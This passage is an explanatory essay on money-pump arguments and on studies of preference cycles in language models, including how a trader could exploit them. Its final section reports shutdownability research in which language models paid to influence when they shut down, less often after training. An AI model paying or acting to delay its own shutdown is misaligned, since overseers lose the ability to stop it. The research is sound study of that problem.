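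A low enough upper limit on utility prevents this. But Kosonen shows that if an agent judges outcomes by adding up everyone's well-being, a limit will sometimes lead it to choose a prospect that is better for no one and worse for some. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* compares the difficulty to the way classical mechanics works well for moderate sizes and speeds but fails at the extremes.

### A rule about one's own acts

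Another approach keeps an absolute rule but applies it only to the agent's own acts. Consider a pharmacist who will never poison anybody. Someone who ranks preventing poisonings above everything else would pay any sum to lower the chance that a stranger poisons somebody. The pharmacist gives that risk an ordinary finite value, so would pay only a limited sum to reduce it. An exploiter can't use either of Gustafsson's near-pumps on the pharmacist unless the risk comes from the pharmacist's own acts.

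The pharmacist still gives up whatever they could have gained by breaking the rule, such as $1 million if somebody offers them that much to poison a rival. But they lose out only when somebody makes such an offer, whereas the lexicographic agent gives something up whenever anyone can reduce the risk a little further.

The pharmacist's rule against poisoning must define what counts as poisoning when the result is uncertain. Any medicine has some tiny chance of killing the patient, so if the rule forbids every act with such a chance, the pharmacist can't dispense anything. If it forbids only acts above a certain risk, the permitted risks can still add up. A thousand prescriptions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of killing the patient, carry about a 0.1% chance of at least one death. A rule against deliberate poisoning avoids both problems because it depends on the pharmacist's intent rather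 than a risk threshold. But it doesn't cover carelessness, so the pharmacist's ordinary preferences determine how much care they take.

It also matters whether the rule covers the pharmacist's future acts. Suppose they think there is a one-in-a-billion chance that they will take a bribe to poison someone next year. If their first concern is never to poison anyone, now or later, they will pay any sum to remove that chance, and the near-pump works again. If the rule only excludes options they have now, they will pay only an ordinary price. But then the rule allows them to take a job today in which they are likely to break it tomorrow.

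## What changes when the agent does not know which offers will come?

The forcing money pumps assume that the agent knows every offer in advance, but shoppers, traders and working AI systems usually don't. When the agent doesn't know which offers will come, some of these pumps fail and others become easier to carry out. It is also harder to tell whether the agent's preferences caused a loss.

An agent can lose to someone who knows more without being irrational, like the person who sold a concert ticket and then bought it back at a higher price. Gustafsson also mentions Briggs's suggestion that what matters is whether the exploiter behaves as the agent expects. A dean who makes up his offers as he goes along knows no more than the professor about what comes next, but he can still surprise a professor who expected only one offer.

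The ticket seller is still $10 poorer, whatever caused the loss. To find out how much of a loss comes from an agent's preferences, we can compare it with what an agent with complete and transitive preferences would lose to the same surprises. Such an agent might miss a gain, for example by selling a bicycle for $100 the day before someone offers $200. But if the trades involve no gambles and it learns nothing new about the goods, it never pays to get back what it started with, because it ranks each thing it accepts above what it gives up. The ticket seller did learn something new about the concert, whereas a professor who pays the dean $45 to end up with contract A again has learned only that the dean had more offers. The professor's loss comes from both ignorance and preferences, since either foresight or a consistent ranking would have prevented it.

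*Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* argues that an agent that is good at logic and mathematics can be exploited by these schemes only if it decides issues one at a time instead of all together. Deciding everything together can have drawbacks, and no agent can include offers it hasn't heard of.

### Memory in place of foresight

An agent that can't foresee offers can still take its past trades into account. Suppose the dean offers the professor his three swaps one at a time, without warning, and charges $15 for each, and that each preference has a margin of $20. The result depends on what the professor remembers.

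| Professor's rule | Swaps accepted | Total paid | Final contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | All three, in every round | $45 a round | A |
| Never buy back a contract you gave up | A for C, then C for B | $30 | B |
| Never swap for anything worse than a contract you once held | A for C | $15 | C |

The second professor stops before the end of the first round, but is left with B, which they rank $20 below A. By that ranking, they end up $50 worse off than they started, while a professor who goes once round the circle loses $45. The dean can also get around the second professor's rule by offering a full professorship with a salary $1 lower, because that isn't the contract they gave up.

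The third professor refuses B because getting it would bring their total payments to $30, and that outcome is worse than A, which they once held. They have paid $15 for a swap worth $20 to them, as a professor with foresight would. But they have to refuse a swap they want, since they would pay up to $20 to have B instead of C.

The graduate with a gap between the law job (A) and the orchestra (B) benefits more from memory. Suppose they toss a coin whenever they have no preference, and the recruiter charges $900 for every swap in either direction. Without memory, they pay an average of $450 per offer for as long as the gap stays the same. If they follow Thornley's policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they turned down, they pay at most once. After they pay $900 to swap to the orchestra, the policy stops them from paying another $900 to swap back, because the law job with $1,800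 less is worse than the law job they gave up.

The precaution pump also fails if the offers are a surprise. In that pump, the graduate pays to avoid later offers, which they can't do without knowing about them.

### When the agent loses what it chose

Thornley's proof that his policy never conflicts with a preference assumes that the agent knows which offers will come. But for ordinary trades, the policy works without foresight if strict preferences are transitive and the agent can always keep what it has. At each offer, what the agent has is not worse than anything it turned down before, so the policy allows keeping it. If the new offer is better than what the agent has, the policy also allows the trade, because by transitivity nothing the agent turned down is better than the new offer.

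The policy can cause problems when the agent can't keep what it has. Suppose the graduate gives up the law job for the orchestra, and the orchestra then goes bankrupt. The law firm will take them back for $500 less, and the only alternative is unemployment. Both options are worse than the original law job, so the policy forbids both. If the graduate treats the policy as a ban on accepting bad offers, they stay unemployed even though they would much rather take the lower-paid law job.

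The graduate can solve this problem simply by ignoring the policy when it forbids every option, and taking the job. With transitive preferences, a policy that forbids an option also forbids everything worse, so it never makes the graduate choose the worse of two options. It conflicts with their preferences only when it forbids everything. Someone who had preferred the orchestra would have lost the same $500, so the gap didn't cause the loss.

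### The penny example

Unexpected offers are a bigger problem for agents whose preferences are not transitive. In the online discussion of Thornley's post, a reader imagined an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C. It first chooses between A and C, and may choose C. It then pays a penny to swap C for B, and another penny to swap B for A. It has then paid two cents for A, which it could have chosen for free at the start.

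Thornley replied that this pump doesn't work on an agent with foresight, which knows that choosing C would lead to A minus two cents and so chooses A. But he had become less convinced that advanced AI systems would know their trades in advance. Without that knowledge the pump seems to work, so he conceded that there may be reason to expect such systems to have transitive preferences. He added that there are also reasons to doubt this, and mentioned a paper that Adam Bales was then writing.

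The concession matters because only the first step depends on an arbitrary choice. If the agent's margins are $20, the trader can charge $15 for each of the two later swaps and the agent will still want both. If the agent chooses C half the time, the trader makes $15 per attempt on average. By contrast, a recruiter who tries the souring trick on the graduate may only move the graduate from one job to another, because the graduate has no preference that would lead back to the law job.

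Memory also helps less here. An agent that remembers giving up A can refuse B because B is worse than A, but then it has to keep C, which it likes less than B.

The reader also found something odd about the version with foresight. The agent would pay a penny for A at the start to avoid ending up with A minus two cents, but if no further offers were coming, it might choose C over a free A. The agent is therefore paying to avoid having more options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but pointed out that the agent never ends up with something it likes less than another available option.

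### The other violations

The ticket holder who violates independence pays the promoter $5,000 to avoid a later offer of $1 million. If they don't expect the offer, they keep the $5,000 and take the $1 million when it is offered. The promoter can do better by reversing the order of the trades. The holder then starts with a two-in-three chance of $1 million, pays $15,000 to swap it for the ticket, and, if the ticket survives the wheel, pays another $90,000 to swap it for $1 million. The promoter makes $75,000 on average. A holder who foresaw the second offer would have refused the first swap.

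This holder can use memory to avoid losing the $90,000, but only by keeping the coin toss when they would rather pay her price for the million.

Remembering earlier choices works better for an agent with imprecise beliefs. Suppose the agent turns down Elga's first bet on rain and is then unexpectedly offered the second. It can remember turning down the first and accept the second, which avoids rejecting both, the only combination worse than taking both. Accepting doesn't go against any of its preferences. For an agent that violates continuity, surprise makes little difference, because a single offer is enough to make it pay.

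### Will advanced AI avoid exploitation?

An agent with complete and transitive preferences needs neither foresight nor memory to avoid going round in circles. This is a reason to expect training to push AI systems towards such preferences, since they will often face offers they didn't foresee. Bales examines how far this kind of reasoning goes. The argument at issue has two main premises:

- Exploitability: an agent that violates any of the four axioms is open to a series of trades that leads to a guaranteed loss.
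- Avoidance: artificial general intelligence (AI that is at least roughly as capable as humans across cognitive tasks) will not be exploitable in this way.

Together, the first two premises imply that such systems will satisfy the axioms and so behave as if they maximize expected utility. Bales adds a third premise, informativeness, which is that knowing this would help us predict what the systems will do, but rejects all three premises.

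An agent that violates only continuity need not suffer a guaranteed loss, so violating the expected-utility axioms doesn't always make an agent exploitable. Bales describes a system that assigns infinite disvalue to infinitely many people suffering, and so would pay a fixed sum to avoid any chance of it. The system still isn't easy to cheat, because if a stranger asks for £100 to prevent such suffering, it has to consider whether the stranger is lying and whether the money could be better used elsewhere. Unlike Thornley, Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model how an AI system behaves.

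The case for avoidance is that developers, competition between systems and AI itself will all push towards competence, and exploitability reduces competence. Bales replies that some successful institutions are exploitable. Company boards face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce a cycle even if every member's preferences are transitive. Competition therefore doesn't always remove cycles. Cycles may still be harmful, because a board that refuses to reopen settled questions is protected from exploitation in the same way as a professor with a memory.

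Bales's comparison of costs and benefits is more persuasive. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the right goods to trade. Satisfying the axioms also doesn't protect an agent from fraud, threats or a trader with better information. Meanwhile, satisfying them has three costs:

1. Developers could have spent the effort on something else. An AI system might lose less money if they taught it more about financial markets.
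2. Maximizing expected utility over a detailed model of the world takes more computation than any system can manage, and even a close approximation can be expensive.
3. A system that designs its own successor may not want to remove a cycle. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor with transitive preferences might pay to get A instead of C, which the original system would consider worse than a waste.

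*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that even if the money-pump arguments succeed, maximizing expected utility is not always the best use of limited resources.

Saying that an agent maximises utility is uninformative on its own, because a utility function can fit any behaviour. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. The agent could be maximising utility, even though this looks like a money pump, if it values a banana most at the first swap, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. To predict anything, we have to know something about what the agent is likely to value.

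Bales still recommends using expected utility theory to model advanced AI, because the pressure to avoid exploitation may push systems closer to maximizing expected utility, especially in common situations and those where exploitation is a serious risk. Bales suggests combining it with other approaches, such as game theory and less formal accounts of goals, but expects even the combination to leave much uncertain.

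This weaker conclusion fits the evidence from surprise offers better than the original argument does. A system that trades with strangers all day has good reason to remove preference cycles among the goods it trades, but much less reason to remove cycles among outcomes that nobody can offer it.

### One possible situation or the likely ones

One premise of Gustafsson's argument against cyclic preferences is that if preferences would force an irrational choice in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. He calls this the principle of preferential invulnerability. The idea is that there is no "rational luck", so a professor with cyclic preferences doesn't become rational by working for an honest dean.

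Gustafsson uses this to answer Richard Pettigrew's objection that an agent may think it will probably never meet an exploiter. It also answers Derek Parfit's objection that cyclic preferences can have good effects.

The principle is reasonable in an argument about what rationality requires, but it can't tell anyone how much to spend on removing a fault. That requires an estimate of the expected cost:

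expected cost = Σ P(s) × L(s),

where P(s) is the probability of meeting a series of offers s, and L(s) is how much more the agent would lose to it than an agent without the fault would. Suppose a professor without memory has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of meeting a dishonest dean, who would take $45 in each of ten rounds. The expected cost is 45 cents a year. If sorting out their preferences would take an afternoon that is worth $50 to them, the effort would need more than a century to pay off.

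An agent can also be at fault under one standard but not the other. Under Gustafsson's principle, a professor whose margins are one cent is at fault, although they can lose at most three cents a round. The ticket seller lost $10 but is not at fault under that principle.

The probability of meeting an exploiter is hard to estimate, partly because it depends on how much there is to gain. Etchart-Vincent suggests that most people wouldn't exploit others this way, because they are inconsistent themselves and wouldn't want the same done to them. Gustafsson replies that this doesn't rule out exploiters who are consistent or who don't live by the golden rule. An AI system may also attract more attention than a professor. If a million copies of it share the professor's preferences, a scheme that takes $450 from one copy could take $450 million from all of them, which would make the fault worth looking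 for. Bales notes that an adversary with access to a system's source code might find some kinds of exploitation easier.

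## Do language models have preferences that can be exploited?

Exploiting a million copies of an AI system with one scheme requires a fault that all the copies share. Researchers have looked for such faults in language models mainly by having the models choose between pairs of options many thousands of times. They have found preference cycles, most of them rare, but have hardly tested whether anyone can make money from them.

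### How to find out what a model prefers

A language model writes text in small units called tokens. At each step it gives every token a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(u_i/τ) ÷ Σ exp(u_j/τ),

where u_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and τ is the temperature. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always produces the token with the highest score, and at higher temperatures its choice is more random.

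To elicit a preference, a researcher describes two options, labels them A and B, and tells the model to answer with one letter. If the model's weights are public, the researcher can read off the probability of each letter. Otherwise, they ask the same question many times and count the answers. Both methods give a choice rate P(X,Y), the share of the time the model picks X over Y.

Many models favour an option because of its label or its place in the list, so researchers usually ask each question in both orders and average the results. But a model that always picks the first option then scores 50% on every pair, the same as one that chooses at random. The forced choice also gives the model no way to report a preferential gap, so a rate of 50% could mean either indifference or a gap. Only sweetening one of the options (making it slightly better) can distinguish the two.

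### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

The transitivity axiom is about fixed preferences, so researchers need a version of it for choice rates. They use two.

- Weak stochastic transitivity: if P(A,B) ≥ ½ and P(B,C) ≥ ½, then P(A,C) ≥ ½.
- Strong stochastic transitivity: under the same conditions, P(A,C) is at least as high as both P(A,B) and P(B,C).

Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 80% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time. These rates violate strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the model to pick A over C at least 80% of the time. But they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only 50%. The model's usual choices rank A first, B second and C third, so there is no cycle to exploit.

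A single set of answers may still look like a cycle. If a researcher asks each of the three questions once, the answers form a circle with probability

0.7 × 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 26%,

which is about what coin tosses would produce. A stable cycle is one that shows up in the choice rates themselves, for example if the model picks A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each. Those rates violate the weak form.

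### Gambles and states of the world

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) used gambles that psychologists had designed to test people. A typical set ranges from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, with the prize falling slightly as the chance of winning rises. Someone who picks the larger prize when two chances look alike, but the better chance when they clearly differ, may choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

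The experiment tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on five sets of five gambles. The models made 60,000 choices between pairs of gambles from the same set, with each pair shown in both orders, ten random seeds and six formats. The formats gave the chances as fractions or percentages, and the prizes as plain numbers, with a dollar sign or with the word "dollars".

Song and colleagues tested the choices against weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture model, which assumes that the chooser randomly draws a transitive ranking for each choice. With up to five options, the mixture model requires that P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1 for any three of them, where P(A,B) is the probability of choosing A over B. In 300 tests of each standard, they found substantial evidence against weak stochastic transitivity once and against the mixture model ten times. All 11 cases came from versions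 trained to chat or follow instructions, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 occurred in the format with percentages and dollar signs.

Stable cycles therefore seem rare in these language models. But the test can't show that their choices depended on what the gambles offered, since a language model that always picked the first gamble would fit the mixture model perfectly.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a much wider range of options, with 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking Earth. They tested 23 models and estimated how often three outcomes picked at random would form a cycle. The rate fell steeply as models got larger, to below 1% for the largest. Since 500 outcomes make about 20.7 million groups of three, even a rate of 1% would mean about 200,000 cycles. An exploiter needs only one cycle,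 but it must consist of things somebody can trade.

The larger models were also more decisive, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as a form of completeness. Greater decisiveness alone reduces accidental cycles. If the rates of 70%, 80% and 60% in the earlier example rose to 97%, 98% and 96%, the ranking would stay the same, but the chance of a cycle in one set of answers would fall from 26% to 4%. Part of the improvement with size may therefore come from less noise rather than fewer stable cycles.

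Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models value a lottery closer to the average utility of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted utilities barely changed when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put the questions after long software logs. The models were less consistent when they could answer freely. On questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility only a little over 60% of the time. A trader deals with an agent's behaviour in such open situations, so the forced choices may understate how erratic the models are.

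### Consistent about returns, but not about position

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, which measured risk. The models had to answer with a single token, without reasoning first. All twelve were averse to risk, and all favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both. The table gives three other scores, with 1 being perfect, for five of the models.

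| Model | Transitivity | Equal treatment of identical portfolios | Unaffected by a worse third portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |

The transitivity score is the share of three-portfolio groups in which the third choice agrees with the ranking implied by the other two, counting only groups where two choices imply a ranking. For models with public weights, Buchanan and Foster read the scores of the answer tokens directly, so random sampling doesn't affect the results. Qwen 3 8B's choices therefore form real cycles in about 4% of these groups, even after a correction for the order of the options.

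The scores in the other two columns are much worse. When both portfolios are identical, a score of 0.836 corresponds to a 58–42 split between the two labels, and a score near zero means the model almost always picks the same label. In the last column, a score of 0.122 corresponds to the odds between two portfolios changing by a factor of about 15 when a third, worse than both, is added.

Buchanan and Foster argue that the position bias has no economic consequence, because it appears only when the portfolios are identical and the model gets the same thing either way. But an exploiter who charges small fees would offer portfolios that are almost identical. Gemma 2 9B splits its choices between identical portfolios about 60–40. By their estimates of how strongly this model responds to returns, the bias affects its choices as much as a difference of about two percentage points in expected return.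 If the bias persisted when the portfolios differed slightly, an exploiter could list the worse one in the favoured position and take almost two percentage points of return, and the model would still choose it more than half the time.

### One ranking or several

The studies by Song, Mazeika and their colleagues suggest that most models have close to a single ranking, with some noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) disputes this. The study tested seven models with public weights on which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people to sacrifice when a car is out of control, which of two cities is larger and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and each model compared every pair in four wordings and both orders, with the two options labelled by random letters.

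For each model and task, they measured how far the choice rates fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, then simulated how large the shortfall would be if the model had one ranking plus random noise. The actual shortfall was larger in nearly every case. This was still true when they analyzed each wording and order separately, so differences in how they asked the questions don't explain it. Some of these models reason before answering, so a lack of time to think doesn't explain it either.

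One of the violations is a cycle. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and to sacrifice the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues explain such patterns with a voting paradox. Suppose a language model answers each question using one of three rankings, A > B > C, B > C > A, or C > A > B, each a third of the time. Two of the three rankings put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so the choice rates form a stable cycle even though every ranking is transitive. In most cases, a statistical model with several rankings predicted held-out choices at least as well as one with a single ranking, and often better.

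A model may use several rankings because it makes systematic errors about a fact, not because it has several sets of values. When asked about city size, for example, DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to use one ranking that put Denver 41st of the 50 cities and two others that put it third.

Failing the test doesn't rule out a single ranking, because a single ranking can violate strong stochastic transitivity if the noise is larger for some options than for others. Suppose three jokes have average scores of 1.5, 1 and 0, and the first joke's score varies widely (a standard deviation of 4) while the others vary little (0.7). The first joke then beats the second 55% of the time, the second beats the third 84% of the time, and the first beats the third only 64% of the time. Mazeika's utility model allows for unequal noise, but the simulations by Chawla and colleagues do not. Unequal noise can't explain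 the cycle about the athlete, because that cycle also violates weak stochastic transitivity.

Several rankings can't be the whole explanation either. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B also failed the test for a single noisy ranking, yet the fitted mixture gave all the weight to one ranking. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise correlated between comparisons could look like several rankings.

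### Few experiments have tried to take the money

Buchanan and Foster warn that a counterparty could use a money pump against a model that trades on someone's behalf, and Song and colleagues cite the money pump as a reason to test for transitivity. But in both experiments the model answered each question with no memory of the others, owned nothing and paid nothing, and its earlier choices had no consequences for later questions. Researchers have measured cycles in language models' preferences far more than they have measured exploitation. The Dutch books that Andrews and Sarkar computed from models' forecasts are also hypothetical.

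The closest thing to a market is an AI welfare experiment in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025), which let Claude models explore four virtual rooms of letters. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, and the other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism, respectively. The models could see their last 100 actions, and in some conditions their choices carried costs or rewards. Their stated preferences generally matched their choices, more closely for some models than for others. In a separate questionnaire, the models gave different answers when the wording changed but the meaning stayed the same. The study did not offer the models a series of swaps that would have returned them to their starting point.

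Researchers could easily test this directly by giving a model an item and some money, offering it swaps around a preference cycle they had already measured, charging a fee for each swap, and recording what it had at the end. They would need to run the series with and without a record of past trades, and with and without advance notice of the offers, since a professor with either memory or foresight loses much less. Swaps among items that the model ranks consistently would show how much of the loss comes from noise. If the model bought bundles of goods at changing prices, researchers could also compute the money pump index, the subject of *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026).

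The existing results also come from models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The trend with size suggests that the strongest current models may be more consistent, but only testing them can establish this.

### Cycles, noise and wording

Suppose a trader offers a model without memory three swaps in turn, from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A. The trader charges a small fee for each swap and repeats each offer until the model accepts. If the fee is too small to change how often the model picks each option, the model ends up back at A having paid three fees, whether its preferences form a stable cycle, its choices are noisy or it is sensitive to order.

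| How the model chooses | Chance of accepting A to C, C to B, B to A | Average number of offers per round |
|---|---|---|
| Stable cycle | 67%, 67%, 67% | 4.5 |
| Ranks A, B, C, with noise | 40%, 80%, 70% | 5.2 |
| Always picks the option listed first | 100%, 100%, 100% | 3 |

The second row uses the choice rates from the earlier example, which contain no cycle. The model still pays three fees a round, almost as quickly as the model with a stable cycle. A higher fee would make this model accept swaps less often, especially the swap from A to C. The model in the last row accepts each swap because the trader lists it first, so it would even swap A for A minus a dollar.

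The simplest protection against exploitation through noise is to set the temperature near zero. The model then always keeps A when offered C, so the round never starts. Asking each question 15 times and taking the majority answer helps less, lowering the chance that the model accepts that swap from 40% to 21%. Both methods make a model with a stable preference cycle easier to exploit. Taking the majority of 15 answers would raise its chance of accepting each swap from 67% to 91%, and at zero temperature it would accept every time.

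Like the professor, a model with a stable preference cycle needs a memory of what it has held, a plan it keeps to, or different preferences. Training can change a model's preferences over a narrow range of goods. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow a utility function with a preset aversion to risk, and its choices closely matched the target. If the cycle instead comes from switching between several transitive rankings, the model would only need to keep the same ranking throughout a series of trades.

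To stop a trader from exploiting the order of the options, a designer can have the model consider every offer in both orders and accept only if it picks the swap both times. A model that always picks the first option would then keep what it has. A program could also rewrite each offer in a standard format, so that the trader can't search for a wording that gets the model to accept. Neither measure removes cyclic preferences that persist across wordings and orders.

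A separate program that keeps accounts could limit the loss in all three cases. It would block any trade that left the model with something it had held before and less money than it had then. The program wouldn't need to know what the model prefers, because it would only compare goods and balances. The model could still pay for two swaps, like the professor who never bought back a contract.

### Training models to have gaps

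The work so far treats inconsistent choices as a fault. Thornley's shutdown proposal instead requires agents designed to have no preference between running for a shorter or longer time. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tried to train such agents on a simple task, collecting coins on a small grid where they could press a button to delay shutdown. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended this to neural networks, tested on grids they had never seen, and to a language model that read descriptions of similar situations.

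The agent goes through the same grid several times, and the reward for collecting a coin on run i is

λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m.

Here c is the value of the coin, m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose, k is the number of available lengths, and a is the number of earlier runs in which it chose the same length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the short one in its first two runs. On the third run, the formula multiplies its reward by 0.9 if it chooses the short length again and by about 1.11 if it switches.

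An agent that remembered its earlier runs could simply alternate. The training hides those runs from it, so the best it can do is to choose each length at random half the time, and then collect as many coins as that length allows. Cullen and colleagues measure the randomness by a neutrality score,

neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l),

where P(l) is the probability that the agent chooses length l. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores 0.47. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

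| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained with PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Neural network trained with A2C | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.00 | 0.96 |

PPO and A2C are two standard training algorithms. With two lengths, a neutrality of 0.75 corresponds to a 79–21 split, and 0.96 to about a 62–38 split. On new grids, the two networks were 11% and 18% more useful than networks trained with an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the two networks from memorizing the training grids.

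The usefulness score leaves out one loss caused by the gap because it measures performance relative to the length of the run, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes. In one of the language model's tasks, the model can reach a coin worth 2 without pressing the button or a coin worth 4 by pressing it. A model trained perfectly in this way picks each option half the time and averages 3, whereas one that only maximized coin value would always get 4. The designers accept this loss in exchange for an agent that has no preference about when it shuts down.

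The same task helps to show that the model has a gap and isn't indifferent, because it doesn't always choose the longer run even though that run gives twice the reward. Outside such training, random choice is weaker evidence. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) shows that even leading models are bad at choosing at random. For example, when asked to write a multiple-choice question, they heavily favour "C". A lopsided split may therefore reflect poor randomizing rather than a preference.

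These experiments also don't include a series of swaps that would leave the agents with a worse version of what they started with. *Towards shutdownable agents*, a later write-up of the work, describes a test in which language models could pay to influence when they shut down. An agent that has the intended gaps in its preferences and follows Thornley's further conditions would never pay.

| | Qwen, before training | Qwen, after | Llama, before training | Llama, after |
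|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where paying is the most likely choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

After training, the models still pay about a quarter of the time, but paying is almost never their most likely choice. Setting the temperature to zero would therefore stop nearly all of these payments, but it would also stop the models from choosing at random between shorter and longer runs, as the training is meant to make them do. A designer would have to remove the randomness only from the decision whether to pay.
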